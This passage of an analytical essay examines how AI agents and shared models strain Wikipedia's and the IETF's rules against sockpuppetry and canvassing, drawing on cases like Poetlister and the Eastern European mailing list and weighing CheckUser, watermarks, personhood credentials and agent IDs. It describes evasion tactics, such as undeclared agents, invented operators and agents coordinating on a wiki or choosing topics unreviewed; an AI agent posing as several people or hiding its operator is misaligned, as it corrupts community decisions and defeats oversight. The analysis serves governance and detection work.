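Wikipedia removed Runcorn's administrator powers on the Arbitration Committee's recommendation and blocked all the accounts indefinitely. Writing as Poetlister, one of the blocked accounts, the operator denied everything, and some editors doubted the findings. Poetlister remained an administrator on Wikiquote, a sister site that collects quotations, because nobody had alleged wrongdoing there. In May 2008 Wikipedia's editors decided that Poetlister had reformed, and they lifted the block.

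They then checked the account from time to time. According to the Signpost's *Wikiquote checkuser found to be sockpuppeteer* (2008), these checks revealed that the same person, whom CheckUser had already exposed once, also ran Cato, an account with CheckUser access on Wikiquote. Another Wikiquote editor with that access monitored Cato's checks, and only one looked improper, a check of one of the operator's own sockpuppets. Cato lost the access on 6 September. A week later the operator confessed and listed the accounts, and Wikipedia reinstated the ban.

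Once investigators had connected the accounts, the per-person rule was easy to apply. Connecting them took about seventeen months from the first suspicions and depended on the operator's careless habits, such as voting twice from one address and copying from the same reference book. Someone running agents could avoid both by giving each agent its own connection, subjects and sources.

### Applying the rule to agents

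In the earlier request for comment, twenty editors want to allow citations to a news site and ten do not, so support stands at 67 per cent. Suppose one operator adds ten agents that all support the site and openly links each one to the operator's own account. Counting by account gives 30 to 10, or 75 per cent, which is well outside the rough range for "no consensus". Counting by operator gives 21 to 10, or 68 per cent, and the count stays at 20 to 10 if the operator was already one of the twenty.

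These ten agents break none of the clauses on deception, although they would still need approval as bots. Their comments may be useful. If one of them has found that the site promptly corrects its mistakes, editors can check this, and it matters just as much if one agent mentions it as if ten do. The drawback is that volunteers would have to read ten comments to learn one person's view, and the rule does not prevent this. A community could reasonably ask the operator to combine the comments.

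If the operator hides the connection, the closer sees 30 to 10 until somebody discovers it. The policy then calls for indefinite blocks on the extra accounts, and any uninvolved administrator may also block the main account. The rule by itself would leave the operator with one voice, but a community might take that away as a penalty. A penalty for the operator is no reason to discard a fact, so if a hidden agent was right about the corrections, another editor can verify the point and raise it again.

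Agents told to argue opposite sides can affect the result even if they add equal numbers to each. Suppose a discussion stands at 24 to 8, which is 75 per cent support, and one operator adds five agents on each side. The count becomes 29 to 13, or 69 per cent, which falls inside the range for "no consensus". On Wikipedia that outcome usually leaves an article as it was, so a balanced set of agents can help whoever opposes a change. The agents would also make the discussion look more divided than it was.

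Under "one operator, one voice", the ten agents count only towards the side the operator personally takes, and not at all if the operator takes none. Their comments can serve as a list of the arguments on each side if the operator has declared them, but undeclared agents break the ban on posing as several people even though they argue different sides. The policy also covers creating an account to argue one side irrationally or offensively in order to push readers towards the other. A model can write a deliberately bad argument as easily as a good one, and a closer may find it hard to tell whether a bad argument is sabotage or the output of a weak model.

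Suppose an operator runs three agents on three companies' models, and all three conclude that the news site is unreliable. The agents still count as one participant, even if using different models provides extra evidence, and the operator can report their agreement in a single comment.

Readers should ask how many other models the operator tried. Someone who consulted ten models and posted the three convenient answers has shown only that three out of ten can agree. An operator can easily discard agents' answers before anyone sees them, which separate reviewers can't normally do to each other. So agreement among one operator's agents is weak evidence unless the operator also reports the answers that disagreed.

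The hardest of these cases is a company that sells agents to thousands of people. Suppose forty customers' agents join the same discussion. If each customer chose the discussion and the position, each customer is an operator, and the closer should count forty voices. If the company made those choices, for example by instructing every agent to defend articles about its clients, the company is the only operator, and the closer should count one voice.

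Wikipedia's bot policy has rules for bots that make edits on other people's instructions, and they would suit a company whose agents edit for its customers fairly well. The preferred method is to make the edit from the instructing editor's own account. If the bot's account makes it instead, the edit must publicly identify the editor who asked for it, and the bot must verify that editor's identity in a way that is hard to fake. The person closing a discussion could then count customers instead of agents. A single company account shared by all the customers would neither identify the customer behind each edit nor verify their identity, and it would probably also break the ban on role accounts.

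A customer may choose the topic while the company's default instructions determine which side to take. Someone then has to decide whether the customer or the company set the task before the rule can be applied. One way to decide would be to ask each customer to confirm the position.

### Where the rule works and where it fails

A closer can apply the rule "one operator, one voice" without measuring how similar two models are or guessing whether an agent with a different persona reached its own conclusion. An operator gets one voice whether they run copies of one model, run several models or type under ten names themselves, and this will still hold when new models replace today's. The rule also removes the reward for running more agents, at least for operators who are honest or get caught.

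The rule works less well when an agent's operator hasn't told it what position to take. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* reports that the agent TomWikiAssist told editors it had picked its own topics and that no human had reviewed its individual edits beforehand. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes it as writing of its articles, "I chose them." Counting such an agent's "support" as its operator's voice could credit that person with an opinion they don't hold, which is why the rule has to be *at most* one voice. A closer could leave the agent out of the count until its operator confirms the position from their own account.

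Agents that coordinate with each other make this worse. The agents on DseWiki did so for weeks, as Willison describes, but they all belonged to OpenAI, so the rule would allow them at most one voice in any decision. If fifty agents with fifty different operators met on a wiki and agreed to back a proposal, a closer who only counted operators would find fifty supporters, even though no human had supported it.

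The rule also depends on knowing who the operator is. TomWikiAssist named an operator, but The Wikipedian pointed out that an agent could invent a name. One person could attribute ten agents to ten fictitious operators and be counted as ten participants. Someone could also post ten foolish comments in an opponent's name to make the opponent appear to be cheating.

Wikipedia's method of linking accounts guards against false claims about who runs an account. Its sockpuppetry policy tells editors to mark a second account from their main one, because only the real owner can do that. An agent's statement about its operator should therefore be disregarded until the named person confirms it. Confirmation doesn't help against fictitious operators, though, because one person may also control all ten main accounts. Poetlister could have truthfully claimed a second account and still concealed the other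 eight.

A different problem arises when the operator is the company that trained the model, because its influence, unlike an ordinary operator's, extends beyond its own agents. Suppose an IETF working group is deciding how websites should signal that AI companies may not train on their text. A developer openly enters one agent, and twenty engineers who work elsewhere ask the same company's model for advice. The rule gives the developer one voice and the engineers twenty, but if training has biased the model towards a weak signal, the developer's product has influenced all twenty-one.

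This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, as with the corporate influence over Bitcoin that thomasbuilds feared. Treating all twenty-one as the developer's voice would be unfair to the engineers, who are separate people and will have to live with the standard. The rule requires counting them separately, which correctly reflects whom they speak for but gives a chair no way to notice that their reasons came from the same source.

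## When separate people rely on the same model

The twenty engineers who ask one company's model for advice are real people, so no rule about extra accounts applies to them. Wikipedia also has rules for real people who act together, which are the nearest precedent for people who share a model, but nobody has settled how broadly those rules apply. The Wikipedian, writing about the TomWikiAssist case, called Wikipedia's old rules "untested in the current circumstances".

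### Rules on recruiting supporters and acting as a group

Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy forbids editors to recruit people, including friends and family, on the site or elsewhere, to create accounts and influence a decision. The policy calls such recruits "meatpuppets", but warns that some people find the term derogatory and that using it usually inflames a dispute. A new user who copies another editor's behaviour, and seems to have joined only to do so, can receive the same penalty as that editor.

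Closers can discount comments without proving that the commenters were recruited. In votes and vote-like discussions, they may disregard new users or give them much less weight, "especially if there are many of them expressing the same opinion". If fifteen accounts created this week all support the news site in the request for comment, the closer can largely disregard them.

The policy also quotes a 2005 Arbitration Committee ruling that Wikipedia may treat the accounts on one side of a dispute as one person's if nobody can tell whether they belong to one person or to several people who edit alike. The ruling applies only while the number of people is in doubt, so it gives no reason to treat editors as one person once they have shown that they are separate people.

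Another clause, in the policy's section on shared computers and internet connections, does allow Wikipedia to treat people known to be separate as a single user. It covers "closely connected users" who edit with the same objectives, even if they have done nothing wrong. A married couple who both edit the article on their town, for example, should disclose the connection and share one allowance of three reverts. If they would rather not disclose it, they should avoid editing the same subjects.

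Wikipedia gives long-standing editors more, but not unlimited, trust. According to its policy, it has sanctioned some who, in the view of its administrative bodies, had not "consistently exercised independent judgment".

A separate guideline covers canvassing, which means inviting people to a discussion in a way that favours one side. The version on Wikimedia Commons, Wikipedia's sister site for images and other media, is titled *Canvassing*. It treats an invitation as acceptable only if it goes to a limited number of places, has neutral wording, reaches an audience not chosen for its opinions, and is public. Someone who thinks they were improperly invited can still take part, though the page suggests that they mention the invitation, and whoever judges the outcome may take it into account.

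Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, was found to have broken English Wikipedia's canvassing rules in June 2026. While editors were debating whether to accept his proposed group for "intellectual diversity", Sanger linked to the debate on X. His post read in part, "Lots opposed. Also lots in favor," according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’*. The wording was close to neutral, but Sanger had spent years accusing Wikipedia of left-wing bias, and the post went to his 91,000 followers. The community banned him on 22 June. *An exclusive club* (Bri, Smallbones and colleagues, 2026) quotes the person who closed the ban discussion, who found general agreement that Sanger had canvassed and was not there to build the encyclopedia. The closer also noted many editors' concern that Sanger was calling for people to expose editors' identities, so the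 case doesn't show what penalty he would have received for canvassing alone.

Canvassing rules are mainly about how people came to join a discussion, so they apply even if everyone who turns up has thought hard about the question. A follower who read the proposal and sincerely liked it would still have been part of a skewed audience.

### The Eastern European mailing list

In 2009 somebody leaked the archives of a private mailing list whose members edited Wikipedia's articles on Eastern Europe. *The Report on Lengthy Litigation* (Warofdreams, 2009) reported that the archives allegedly showed a long history of collusion. The members were established editors, not newcomers recruited for one vote, and one of them, Piotrus, was an administrator.

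The Arbitration Committee suspended the usual stage at which the parties and other editors draft proposals. By mid-December the case was in its thirteenth week, and the arbitrators were still divided over penalties. One draft combined bans for three members with an amnesty for everyone on the list whom the committee did not sanction. Other arbitrators wanted to ban more people.

The final decision named ten members, according to The Signpost's *Arbitration report* (2010). Piotrus and another editor, Digwuren, received bans, and Piotrus also lost administrator powers. The other eight received topic bans, which barred them from certain subjects. Two of these lasted six months and four lasted a year.

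Each member was a separate person, and each may have believed everything they wrote. The problem was that other editors couldn't see the arrangement. If five members had supported the same wording on a talk page, an outsider would have assumed that five people had come across the dispute and reached the same view independently. The committee still penalised the ten members separately and to different degrees, rather than treating them as one user.

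Both this group and a similar one on Russian Wikipedia were discovered because someone published their messages. The Insider reports that 24 Russian Wikipedia users began coordinating edits on the Armenian-Azerbaijani conflict by mailing list in 2009, until an Armenian joined the list, published its contents and took the matter to the site's arbitration committee. People who separately ask a model for advice leave no such archive, because they never write to each other. Only the company that serves the model might have records of all their conversations.

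Editors on English Wikipedia still refer to the 2009 case. A 2024 request for arbitration alleged that editors were promoting a pro-Palestinian view through a Discord chat group and an "EEML-style mailing list", after the initials of the 2009 case. The committee declined the request, according to *Open letter to WMF about court case breaks one thousand signatures* (Bluerasberry, Bri and QuicoleJR, 2024).

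In *WikiProject Tropical Cyclones* (2022), Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee agreed unanimously that discussing Wikipedia elsewhere is "unavoidable and generally appropriate", but that it becomes improper when people use it to arrange something that would be improper on Wikipedia itself. Three weather editors had done this when they used up their own three reverts in disputes and then asked others on Discord to step in. An article in the Jewish Journal about an editor banned for acting on off-site requests overstates the rule by describing any off-site coordination of editing as prohibited.

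Under the same decision, it is reasonable to presume that editors could be coordinating if the same editors repeatedly turn up to support the same point of view, especially if most of them had little to do with the dispute before. People who judge consensus in divisive cases should then avoid giving too much weight to the number of participants.

### Whether the rules reach strangers who ask one model

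These rules rest on three grounds: somebody recruited the participants, the participants coordinated, or they did not use independent judgment. Twenty established editors might each ask the same model whether the news site is reliable, without knowing about one another, and then comment in support.

| Rule | When it applies | Does it cover the twenty editors? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on recruiting | Someone brings people in to influence a decision | No |
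| Canvassing guideline | An invitation is excessive, slanted, partisan or secret | No |
| Less weight for new users | Many new accounts express one opinion | No, but it would if they were new |
| 2005 ruling | Nobody can tell whether similar accounts belong to one person | Only while that doubt lasts |
| Closely connected users | Connected people edit with the same objectives | No, unless using the same model counts as a connection |
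| Presumption of coordination | The same group keeps backing the same view | It may seem to, wrongly |
| Independent judgment | An editor consistently fails to exercise it | Depends on how they used the model |

Recruitment could still happen in another way. If the model's provider set its assistant to tell users about the discussion and encourage them to comment, the provider would be canvassing on a scale that Sanger could not match. A campaigner who gave followers a prompt to paste into a chatbot would be doing the same with fewer resources. But nobody has recruited editors who find the discussion themselves and then ask the model for advice.

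The twenty editors have not coordinated either. Competition law has a similar problem with companies that behave as if they had a deal when nobody can find an explicit one. Zheng (2020), in *A Knowledge Theory of Tacit Agreement*, proposes that a tacit agreement exists when the companies' communications, though not explicit, give them "constructive knowledge" of each other's intent to conspire, meaning that they knew or should have known of it. By that standard the editors have no tacit agreement, because although they may all know that the model is popular, none of them knows who else will ask it about this news site or what those people want.

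Independent judgment is harder to assess because the phrase has two meanings. In Wikipedia's policy, it means editors make up their own minds instead of doing what somebody else wants. In statistics, judgments are independent if one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. An editor who reads the model's answer critically, opens both articles it cites and finds them accurate has used independent judgment in the policy's sense. But if the model left out a third article, which exposed the site's invented interviews, nineteen equally careful editors will probably miss it too.

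Wikipedia could reasonably sanction an editor who pastes a model's verdict into one discussion after another without reading it, but it would be unfair to sanction a careful editor who followed the policy. If twenty careful editors relied on the same model, though, someone closing a discussion about whether a site is reliable should not count their agreement as twenty separate checks.

The 2005 ruling raises a different difficulty, because similar habits are weaker evidence than they used to be that two accounts belong to the same person. Suppose a closer starts with a 10% suspicion that two accounts do. If 80% of such pairs write alike, but only 2% of unrelated pairs do, finding that these two write alike raises the suspicion to about 82%. If so many people use one model that 40% of unrelated pairs write alike, the same finding raises the suspicion only to about 18%. A closer who still applied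 the ruling as in 2005 would then mostly be treating unrelated people as one person.

### Arguments for and against merging strangers

The case for treating the twenty editors as one voice is that they give the same reasoning twenty times. If the model gave each of them the same three points in favour of the news site, the closer learns little about the site after reading them once, but other participants still have to read and answer every repetition. Wikipedia sets a precedent by discounting crowds of new users who share an opinion, even without proof that anyone misbehaved. Some open-source projects similarly limit how many seats one employer's staff can hold.

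Sparing unconnected editors who used the same model also makes it easier for people who do coordinate to hide it. Ten editors who had privately agreed to back each other could claim that their arguments were identical because they had all asked the same model. Unless somebody leaked their messages, whoever closed the discussion would struggle to prove otherwise.

But people have always shared sources. Twenty editors who read the same newspaper review may repeat the same three points, and nobody counts them as one editor. A model has more influence than a newspaper in some ways, because it answers the exact question under discussion, can also draft the comment, and can do this in every discussion on the site. Newspaper readers have to work out for themselves how a review bears on Wikipedia's guidelines, and they will make different mistakes. The comparison is therefore a good reason to keep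 counting the people separately, but a weaker reason to treat their arguments as separate discoveries.

Merging similar messages would also most disadvantage people who write in a second language. Farrell and Feng accept in the IETF draft on machine-written messages that AI translation could open discussions to "many more capable engineers". Four engineers in four countries might each find a different reason to object to a protocol and use the same model to put it into English. If a chair merged messages that sound alike, their four objections would count as one, while an objection from a native speaker who wrote unaided would still count separately. Wikipedia's rule on striking machine-written comments partly allows for this, because it exempts text that a model has "merely refined", as quoted in *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*. But a reader can't reliably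 tell refined text from generated text by its style.

The editors also didn't intend to rely on the same model. Even if merging their views isn't meant as a punishment, it would reduce each person's say because of what strangers did. If twenty editors consulted the model over a week, the first editor's view would count fully until a second editor consulted it, then for half, and by the end of the week for a twentieth. No editor could predict this, or prevent it except by keeping quiet about using the model. Editors who disclosed their use would lose influence to those who hid it, and the closer would soon have no disclosures to work with.

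Most of these objections are to treating separate people as one, while most of the opposing arguments are about the reasons people give. A closer can therefore count twenty editors as twenty people and the three points they share as three points. The Commons page on canvassing supports this approach. It says that outcomes should reflect the weight of the arguments rather than the number of contributors, and that one compelling argument can outweigh many comments when Commons is deciding whether it can legally keep a file. The IETF similarly holds that a hundred recruits with nothing new to add should not change a result.

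### A thousand people who each send an agent

The twenty editors at least wrote their own comments. Suppose instead that a wiki proposes requiring every editor to confirm each login with a code sent to a phone. Forty editors write their own comments, all in support. Another thousand each send an agent to comment for them, and all the agents run on the same model. Seven hundred of the agents oppose the proposal because their *principals*, the people they represent, have no phone or don't want to give out their number. The other three hundred support it.

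All thousand agents, on both sides, also say that phone codes would stop very few break-ins. If they all got this from the model's training, repeating it a thousand times makes it no more likely to be true, so in this case it is right to merge their statements and count them as one. An administrator with records of how past break-ins happened should outweigh all the agents on this point. If the records show that codes would have stopped most of those break-ins, the wiki's community should rely on the records.

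But merging the objections themselves would be a serious mistake. Counted by person, 340 editors support the proposal and 700 oppose it. If all the agents count as one participant, 40 editors support it and the only other participant is divided, so the proposal passes and 700 people can't easily log in. Their interests remain separate even though they chose the same model to represent them. If a thousand tenants hire one law firm, a judge may read the firm's legal argument once, but a thousand tenants could still lose their homes.

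How much the seven hundred should matter depends on the community. On Wikipedia, where rules need the acceptance of the people who work under them, seven hundred unhappy editors would be a strong reason to reconsider. An IETF chair would want to know that the design shuts out people without phones, but hearing it once might be enough, because the IETF does not try to represent anyone.

All of this assumes that the agents speak for their principals. If the model tends to oppose anything that asks for a phone number, the seven hundred objections could be the model's default opinion under seven hundred names. They would then be poor evidence and would not represent any of the principals.

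The best sign that an agent represents its principal's view is that the principal settled on that view before asking for a draft, as Feng does. A principal could show this by adding a sentence or two of their own to the agent's comment, in any language, such as "I share a phone with my sister and can't use it for this." Approval afterwards is weaker evidence, because many people will click "yes" on anything reasonable.

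If a thousand agents took part, a wiki could ask a hundred randomly chosen principals for their opinions before they saw what their agents had posted, and then compare the two. The overall rate of agreement can mislead. Suppose eighty of the hundred principals oppose the proposal and twenty support it, but all hundred agents oppose it. The agents match their principals 80% of the time, yet they misreport all twenty supporters, and they would have done as well with no information about their principals. A more useful measure is how often an agent reports its principal's view when that view differs from the model's default.

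The wiki or the company could find the model's default answer by running it on the same question many times with no information about any principal. It could then swap the instructions and background of two agents whose principals disagree. The agents are responding to their principals if their positions swap too, but not if both keep giving the default answer. Agents that pass this test could still misreport how strongly people feel, as happened in Feng's hedging drafts.

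Some people will dictate a position to their agents, and others will never have heard of the proposal. Many will fall in between, having told their agents something about themselves and left the rest to the model. Feng is developing an agent called Odyssey that keeps a long-term record of what its user cares about, how they reason and which positions they have taken. Its output is meant to come closer over time to what the user would have written. Farrell and Feng report no measurements of how close it comes, and even a good record of someone's past views may not show what they would think about a question they have never considered.

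In those cases, a closer can trust an agent's report of its principal's circumstances more than the agent's conclusion. An agent can accurately report that its principal has no phone even if the model arrived at its opposition to the proposal without the principal's input. The closer then knows that the proposal would cause this person a problem, but not whether they would put up with it for the sake of security.

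Agents also have to respond as the discussion continues, and the thousand copies are likely to find the same replies persuasive. Suppose a supporter of the proposal offers to let people use an app on a computer instead of a phone, and all seven hundred agents withdraw their objections within a minute. This might be a real solution, or the supporter may have found wording that the model readily accepts. Some principals may edit from library computers where they can't install anything, so the closer should ask the agents to put the offer to their principals before recording the objection as met.

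## Finding out which contributions share a source

A closer has to find out which comments share a source before giving each operator one voice or weighing a repeated argument only once. Wikipedia's editors have spent two decades learning to link accounts run by the same person. Their methods still work on some agents, because a computer has to send the comments. But they reveal almost nothing about which model wrote a comment or supplied the opinion in it.

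### How Wikipedia links accounts

A Wikipedia editor who suspects that several accounts belong to one person can open a case on the public sockpuppet investigations page. The page requires them to provide evidence immediately, including links to particular edits. A clerk or administrator then compares how the accounts behave. Behaviour alone settles most cases, according to Wikipedia's guide to filing sockpuppet investigations.

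If behaviour leaves doubt, or if there may be other unnoticed accounts, investigators can ask for a check with CheckUser, the tool that exposed Runcorn. It gives a few trusted editors access to confidential data. According to its manual, Meta-Wiki's *Help:CheckUser*, the tool shows the internet (IP) addresses an account has used, the other accounts that edited from those addresses, and details that each browser sends, such as its version, operating system and language. The person running the check reports that a common operator is confirmed, likely, possible or unlikely, that the accounts are probably unrelated, or that the check was inconclusive.

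Both ends of this scale are less certain than they sound. A match shows that two accounts used the same address and device, but according to Wikipedia's page on dealing with sockpuppets, this doesn't prove that the same person runs both. A finding of "unrelated" means only that the tool found no connection. Under Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy, CheckUser can never confirm with certainty that two accounts are unconnected, and the people who run it refuse requests from editors who want to prove their innocence. An editor wrongly accused of running ten agents therefore has no technical way to clear their name.

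Privacy rules also limit the tool. Its users need a good reason to check a specific account, and they almost never publicly connect a named account with an IP address. Since 4 November 2025, edits by people who haven't logged in have shown a temporary account name instead of an IP address, so ordinary editors can no longer use the address as a clue.

CheckUser can link agents if their operator runs them from one connection, but it can also link unrelated people. According to the manual, edits from a web-hosting company's addresses almost always come from a hijacked server. Today an honest operator may rent a server from such a company to run an agent. Twenty strangers who rent from the same company could share a range of addresses and send identical browser details, and so look like one person.

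Investigators can learn even less about models from the tool. It records the machine that contacted Wikipedia, which is often not the machine that ran the model. An operator's program typically sends a question to the model's provider, receives text, and posts it to Wikipedia. If two operators in different countries use the same model this way, nothing in Wikipedia's data connects them.

The investigation pages also build up a public record. Mantzarlis (2026), in *How to investigate potential sockpuppets and manipulation on Wikipedia*, reports that almost 28,000 people have been identified as running deceptive groups of accounts. Claire Wilmot, a journalist who investigated a public relations firm's edits for its clients, told Mantzarlis that Wikipedia's records could corroborate what Wilmot's sources said. The sources still mattered because the firm worked through a contractor. An agent's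 edit history could likewise show what it did and when, but identifying whoever set its task would require another source.

### Why similar writing proves less than it used to

In November 2022, The Signpost told Wikipedia's editors that their use of language was "like a fingerprint" and that simple software could use it to link accounts. OpenAI released ChatGPT two days later, and many honest editors may now use the same patterns of language. Adair reports that Wikipedia's guideline lets editors accept a model's suggestions for refining their own prose.

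A discussion among thirty people contains 435 pairs of participants. At the 2% rate of chance resemblance assumed earlier, about nine pairs would look suspicious, and investigators could check each one. At the 40% rate, 174 pairs would look suspicious.

Investigators could reduce the problem by putting the disputed question to several popular models and disregarding any phrases and arguments that recur in the answers, since the assistants would have written those anyway. Other similarities, such as an interest in the same two unconnected subjects or a habit of backing the same editor in both, would still point to a person.

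Software that compares meaning instead of style has a similar weakness. *Identifying Sock-Puppets on Wikipedia*, by Prieto Chavana, Inskip and colleagues (Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 2024), tested one such method on 13,483 revisions by 1,988 editors to pages about Ukraine. Wikipedia had blocked 855 of these editors, most often for sockpuppetry. The researchers used a language model to represent the meaning of each edit as numbers, averaged the results for each editor, and grouped editors with similar averages into 176 clusters.

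The clusters mostly followed the topics people wrote about, and did not reliably separate legitimate editing from illegitimate. One contained eight accounts fighting over casualty figures. Wikipedia had banned four of them for sockpuppetry, and all four belonged to the same person, so the method had found a real group. But treating the whole cluster as one person would have merged that person with four other editors.

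The test was also easier than real use would be. Blocked editors made up 43% of the sample, and the researchers had adjusted the method to favour clusters whose members shared a reason for being blocked. They suggest using extremely high similarity only to pick out accounts for people to examine. Wikimedia's own researchers similarly preferred a model that lists similar users over one that declares an account a sockpuppet, because false positives were likely, according to Meta-Wiki's *Sockpuppet detection in Wikimedia projects*. Wikimedia's developers have since built software that suggests suspicious accounts to investigators, according to *Display suggested investigations to CheckUsers* (2025), a task on their project tracker.

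Another approach is to trace text to the model that wrote it. A developer can watermark a model's output by embedding a signal that software can later detect. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, warn that such tools are not perfectly accurate even on unaltered text. Small error rates matter when few comments come from the model. For example, a test might recognise 90% of a model's text but wrongly flag 5% of everything else. If three comments out of thirty came from the model, about a third of the test's flags would be wrong.

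Even a perfect test for machine-written text would miss editors who put a model's opinion in their own words, because it would detect the model's wording and not its influence. Adler and colleagues give a related example in which a group of AI-run accounts only reposts what real people wrote. The accounts are deceptive, but there is no machine-written text to find.

### Why open communities cannot verify separate identities alone

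Wikipedia's difficulty is an example of a general problem in computer security. Douceur (2002) argued in *The Sybil Attack* that when strangers know each other only through messages, one party can always pose as several unless a trusted authority certifies that each identity belongs to a different party, or conditions hold that Douceur considered unrealistic for large systems. Douceur was writing about networks that give the same task to several machines so that one failure does no harm. That protection is lost if a single machine poses as all of them.

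Without an authority to verify identities, members of a network can test newcomers themselves. They might give each one a hard puzzle to limit how many identities one party can claim. A party with fifty times the resources of the weakest honest member can still solve fifty puzzles at once and pass as fifty newcomers. Everyone also has to take the test at the same time, or even a weak party could collect unlimited identities by solving one puzzle after another.

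Members can also rely on each other to vouch for newcomers. If five members' vouches are enough for acceptance, a party that controls five members can get as many invented newcomers accepted as it likes. A party that controls no members and can pass only one test at a time may still gain extra identities if members test newcomers at different times. With a hundred honest members, it could present a different identity to each group of five and end up with twenty identities.

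Volunteer communities have usually relied on effort as the test of whether contributions come from different people. One person used to need a great deal of time to write twenty sensible comments in twenty voices, or to build twenty reputations, and few people thought it worthwhile. With agents, an operator can do this with little effort, while an honest volunteer may still have only an hour a week. Asking newcomers to do more work before their support counts would therefore exclude some volunteers before it hindered the operator.

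Many systems implicitly rely on an authority. Douceur pointed out that a network which identifies machines by IP address depends on the organisations that allocate addresses, and that an apparently unrelated technical change can undermine it. CheckUser also depends on these organisations, and the growth of rented servers is one such change.

Physical contact can help show that participants are separate people. Douceur's model excludes such contact, but he observed that methods for establishing people's identities online generally depend on some direct interaction in the physical world. Someone at an in-person IETF meeting can hum only once. However, the IETF confirms its decisions on mailing lists, where Douceur's argument applies in full.

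A trusted authority would also solve only part of the problem that interested Douceur. Twenty machines certified as separate can still share a fault, just as twenty separate people can repeat one model's mistake.

### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues propose an authority, such as a government, that would know very little about what people do online. It would check that someone is a real person who hasn't enrolled before and give them one digital credential. The holder could show a website that they have a valid credential by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. Each site would see a different pseudonym. Even if the sites and the authority pooled their records, they couldn't use the credential to connect the person's activity on different sites.

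The proposal limits people to one credential *per issuer*, and Adler and colleagues want several issuers so that no single institution controls access. If a wiki accepted four issuers, one person could open four verified accounts. In the request for comment about the news site, four more supporters would lift support just above the rough range for "no consensus". Credentials would still put a known limit on the number of false supporters, which doesn't exist today.

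A limit of one verified account per person would take away the private second accounts that Wikipedia allows, and a limit of three would let someone comment three times in the same discussion. Adler and colleagues say a site could count how often someone has used a credential for a given purpose. A wiki could therefore apply the limit to each discussion instead of the whole site. A person could then have two private accounts but verify only one of them in any request for comment.

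Credentials could also help with declared agents. Adler and colleagues suggest that credentials could link several agents to one person without revealing that person's identity. A closer could then apply "one operator, one voice" without asking anyone for a name. This would have avoided the awkwardness over TomWikiAssist's operator.

The privacy protection covers only the credential. A wiki would still see its editors' IP addresses, and other forms of online tracking would continue. Some people might stop contributing for fear of exposure, even if the fear was unfounded. Others couldn't enrol. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that about 850 million people have no official identity document, and they warn that hostile governments could deny credentials to dissidents. If closers discounted unverified comments, these people would lose influence over articles about their own countries.

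Holders can also lend or lose their credentials, so Adler and colleagues call for expiry dates or regular checks that the original holder still has control. World ID, a system already in use, enrols people by scanning their irises with a device called the Orb. *BioBind* (2026) describes World ID's later face check as running on the user's phone. Draft specifications, still in beta on 31 October 2026, would instead match faces inside a protected part of a cloud server and tie the result to the user's credential and the specific request. This could show a site that the holder was present at that moment, but the server would handle raw biometric data.

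Even a face check at the moment of posting wouldn't show whose opinion the comment contains. Adler and colleagues accept that someone could hand a verified account to an agent, and that this might be hard for a site to detect. An editor could also type out a model's opinion without handing over the account, and the credential would be just as valid.

### Identifiers for agents

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) note in *IDs for AI Systems* that a proof of personhood does not identify an AI system. They propose giving an ID to each instance, roughly a single chat session. The ID would combine a unique label with information such as the model's documentation, the company running it, past incidents, and links to any instances that created this one. If the IDs of twenty agents in a discussion all led back to the same instance, a closer would know that they were not twenty independent participants.

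An ID is trustworthy only if nobody can alter it in transit, forge the issuer's name, or attach it to a different instance. Digital signatures and existing internet standards can help prevent all three. The reader must also trust the issuer, because a signature can't guarantee that the issuer told the truth.

Chan and colleagues suggest that attaching a user's identity to an agent's ID may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings, such as critical infrastructure, and that IDs could show different information to different readers. A Wikipedia discussion would hardly count as high-stakes, so an agent's ID there might name the model but not the operator. The closer needs to know only whether two agents have the same operator, and combining the ID with a personhood credential could show that.

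An ID would also not show whether the operator threw away other answers. Under Chan and colleagues' definition, asking a chatbot to regenerate a response creates a new instance, so the posted comment would carry one valid ID and no trace of the earlier attempts.

Most later work has tried to establish who is sending a request and who authorised it. Web Bot Auth, for example, lets a website check a signature on each request against a registered key. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can also use an authenticated agent identity, so the signature doesn't show that a language model took part. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes an identity layer that would establish which agent is acting, for whom and with what authority. The US standards institute, NIST, has begun work on this, but companies that sell agents increasingly issue identifiers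 in their own formats. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes identifiers that have meaning only within the system that issued them from those that work everywhere, and a wiki open to everyone would need the second kind.

Evidence about the model itself is weaker. Google's A2A protocol has agents describe themselves on "Agent Cards", but *AI Identity* (2026) warns that no third party vouches for the model behind a card, so an operator can publish whatever it likes. *AI Identity* adds that someone can make unlimited copies of an agent that are cryptographically identical. *AgentDID* (2026) comes nearer to what a closer needs by proposing that an issuer test whether an agent runs on the model it claims before certifying it. The operator could still switch models after the test, so a certificate would need regular renewal.

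*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) argues that because an agent has no body, its uniqueness has to depend on its model, operator and declared capabilities. A closer would get a different count from each of these and shouldn't combine the counts into one. The table shows what different checks could reveal about twenty supporting comments if everyone complied, the wiki accepted credentials from a single issuer, and agents' IDs recorded both operator and model.

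| Where the comments came from | CheckUser | Personhood credentials | Agent IDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator, one model | A link, if the agents share a connection | One person | One operator, one model |
| One operator, four models | A link, if the agents share a connection | One person | One operator, four models |
| Twenty operators, one model | Usually no link | Twenty people | Twenty operators, one model |
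| Twenty people who each consulted the model | Usually no link | Twenty people | Nothing, because no agent posted |

A wiki would have trouble making agent IDs compulsory. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) observes that a service can more easily demand IDs if it expects to deal only with agents, but a wiki deals mostly with people. A comment without an ID could come from a person or an undeclared agent. IDs also carry risks for those who use them honestly, since attackers could steal them or use them to target particular agents and their users.

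### What developers and contributors could disclose

The company that serves a model has information that no wiki can collect. It could give its agents IDs, or confirm from its records that a given comment came from its model. With that help, the Wikimedia Foundation might have spent less effort working out whose agents had edited its sites. But nobody can do this for a model with public weights that people run on their own computers.

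A company might also help when people only ask its model for advice. In the request for comment about the news site, the company could report that roughly 300 users had asked its model about the site that week and that the model usually called the site reliable. The closer would then know that many commenters might share a source, without the company naming any of them. The report wouldn't show which of the 300 users commented or whether they took the advice.

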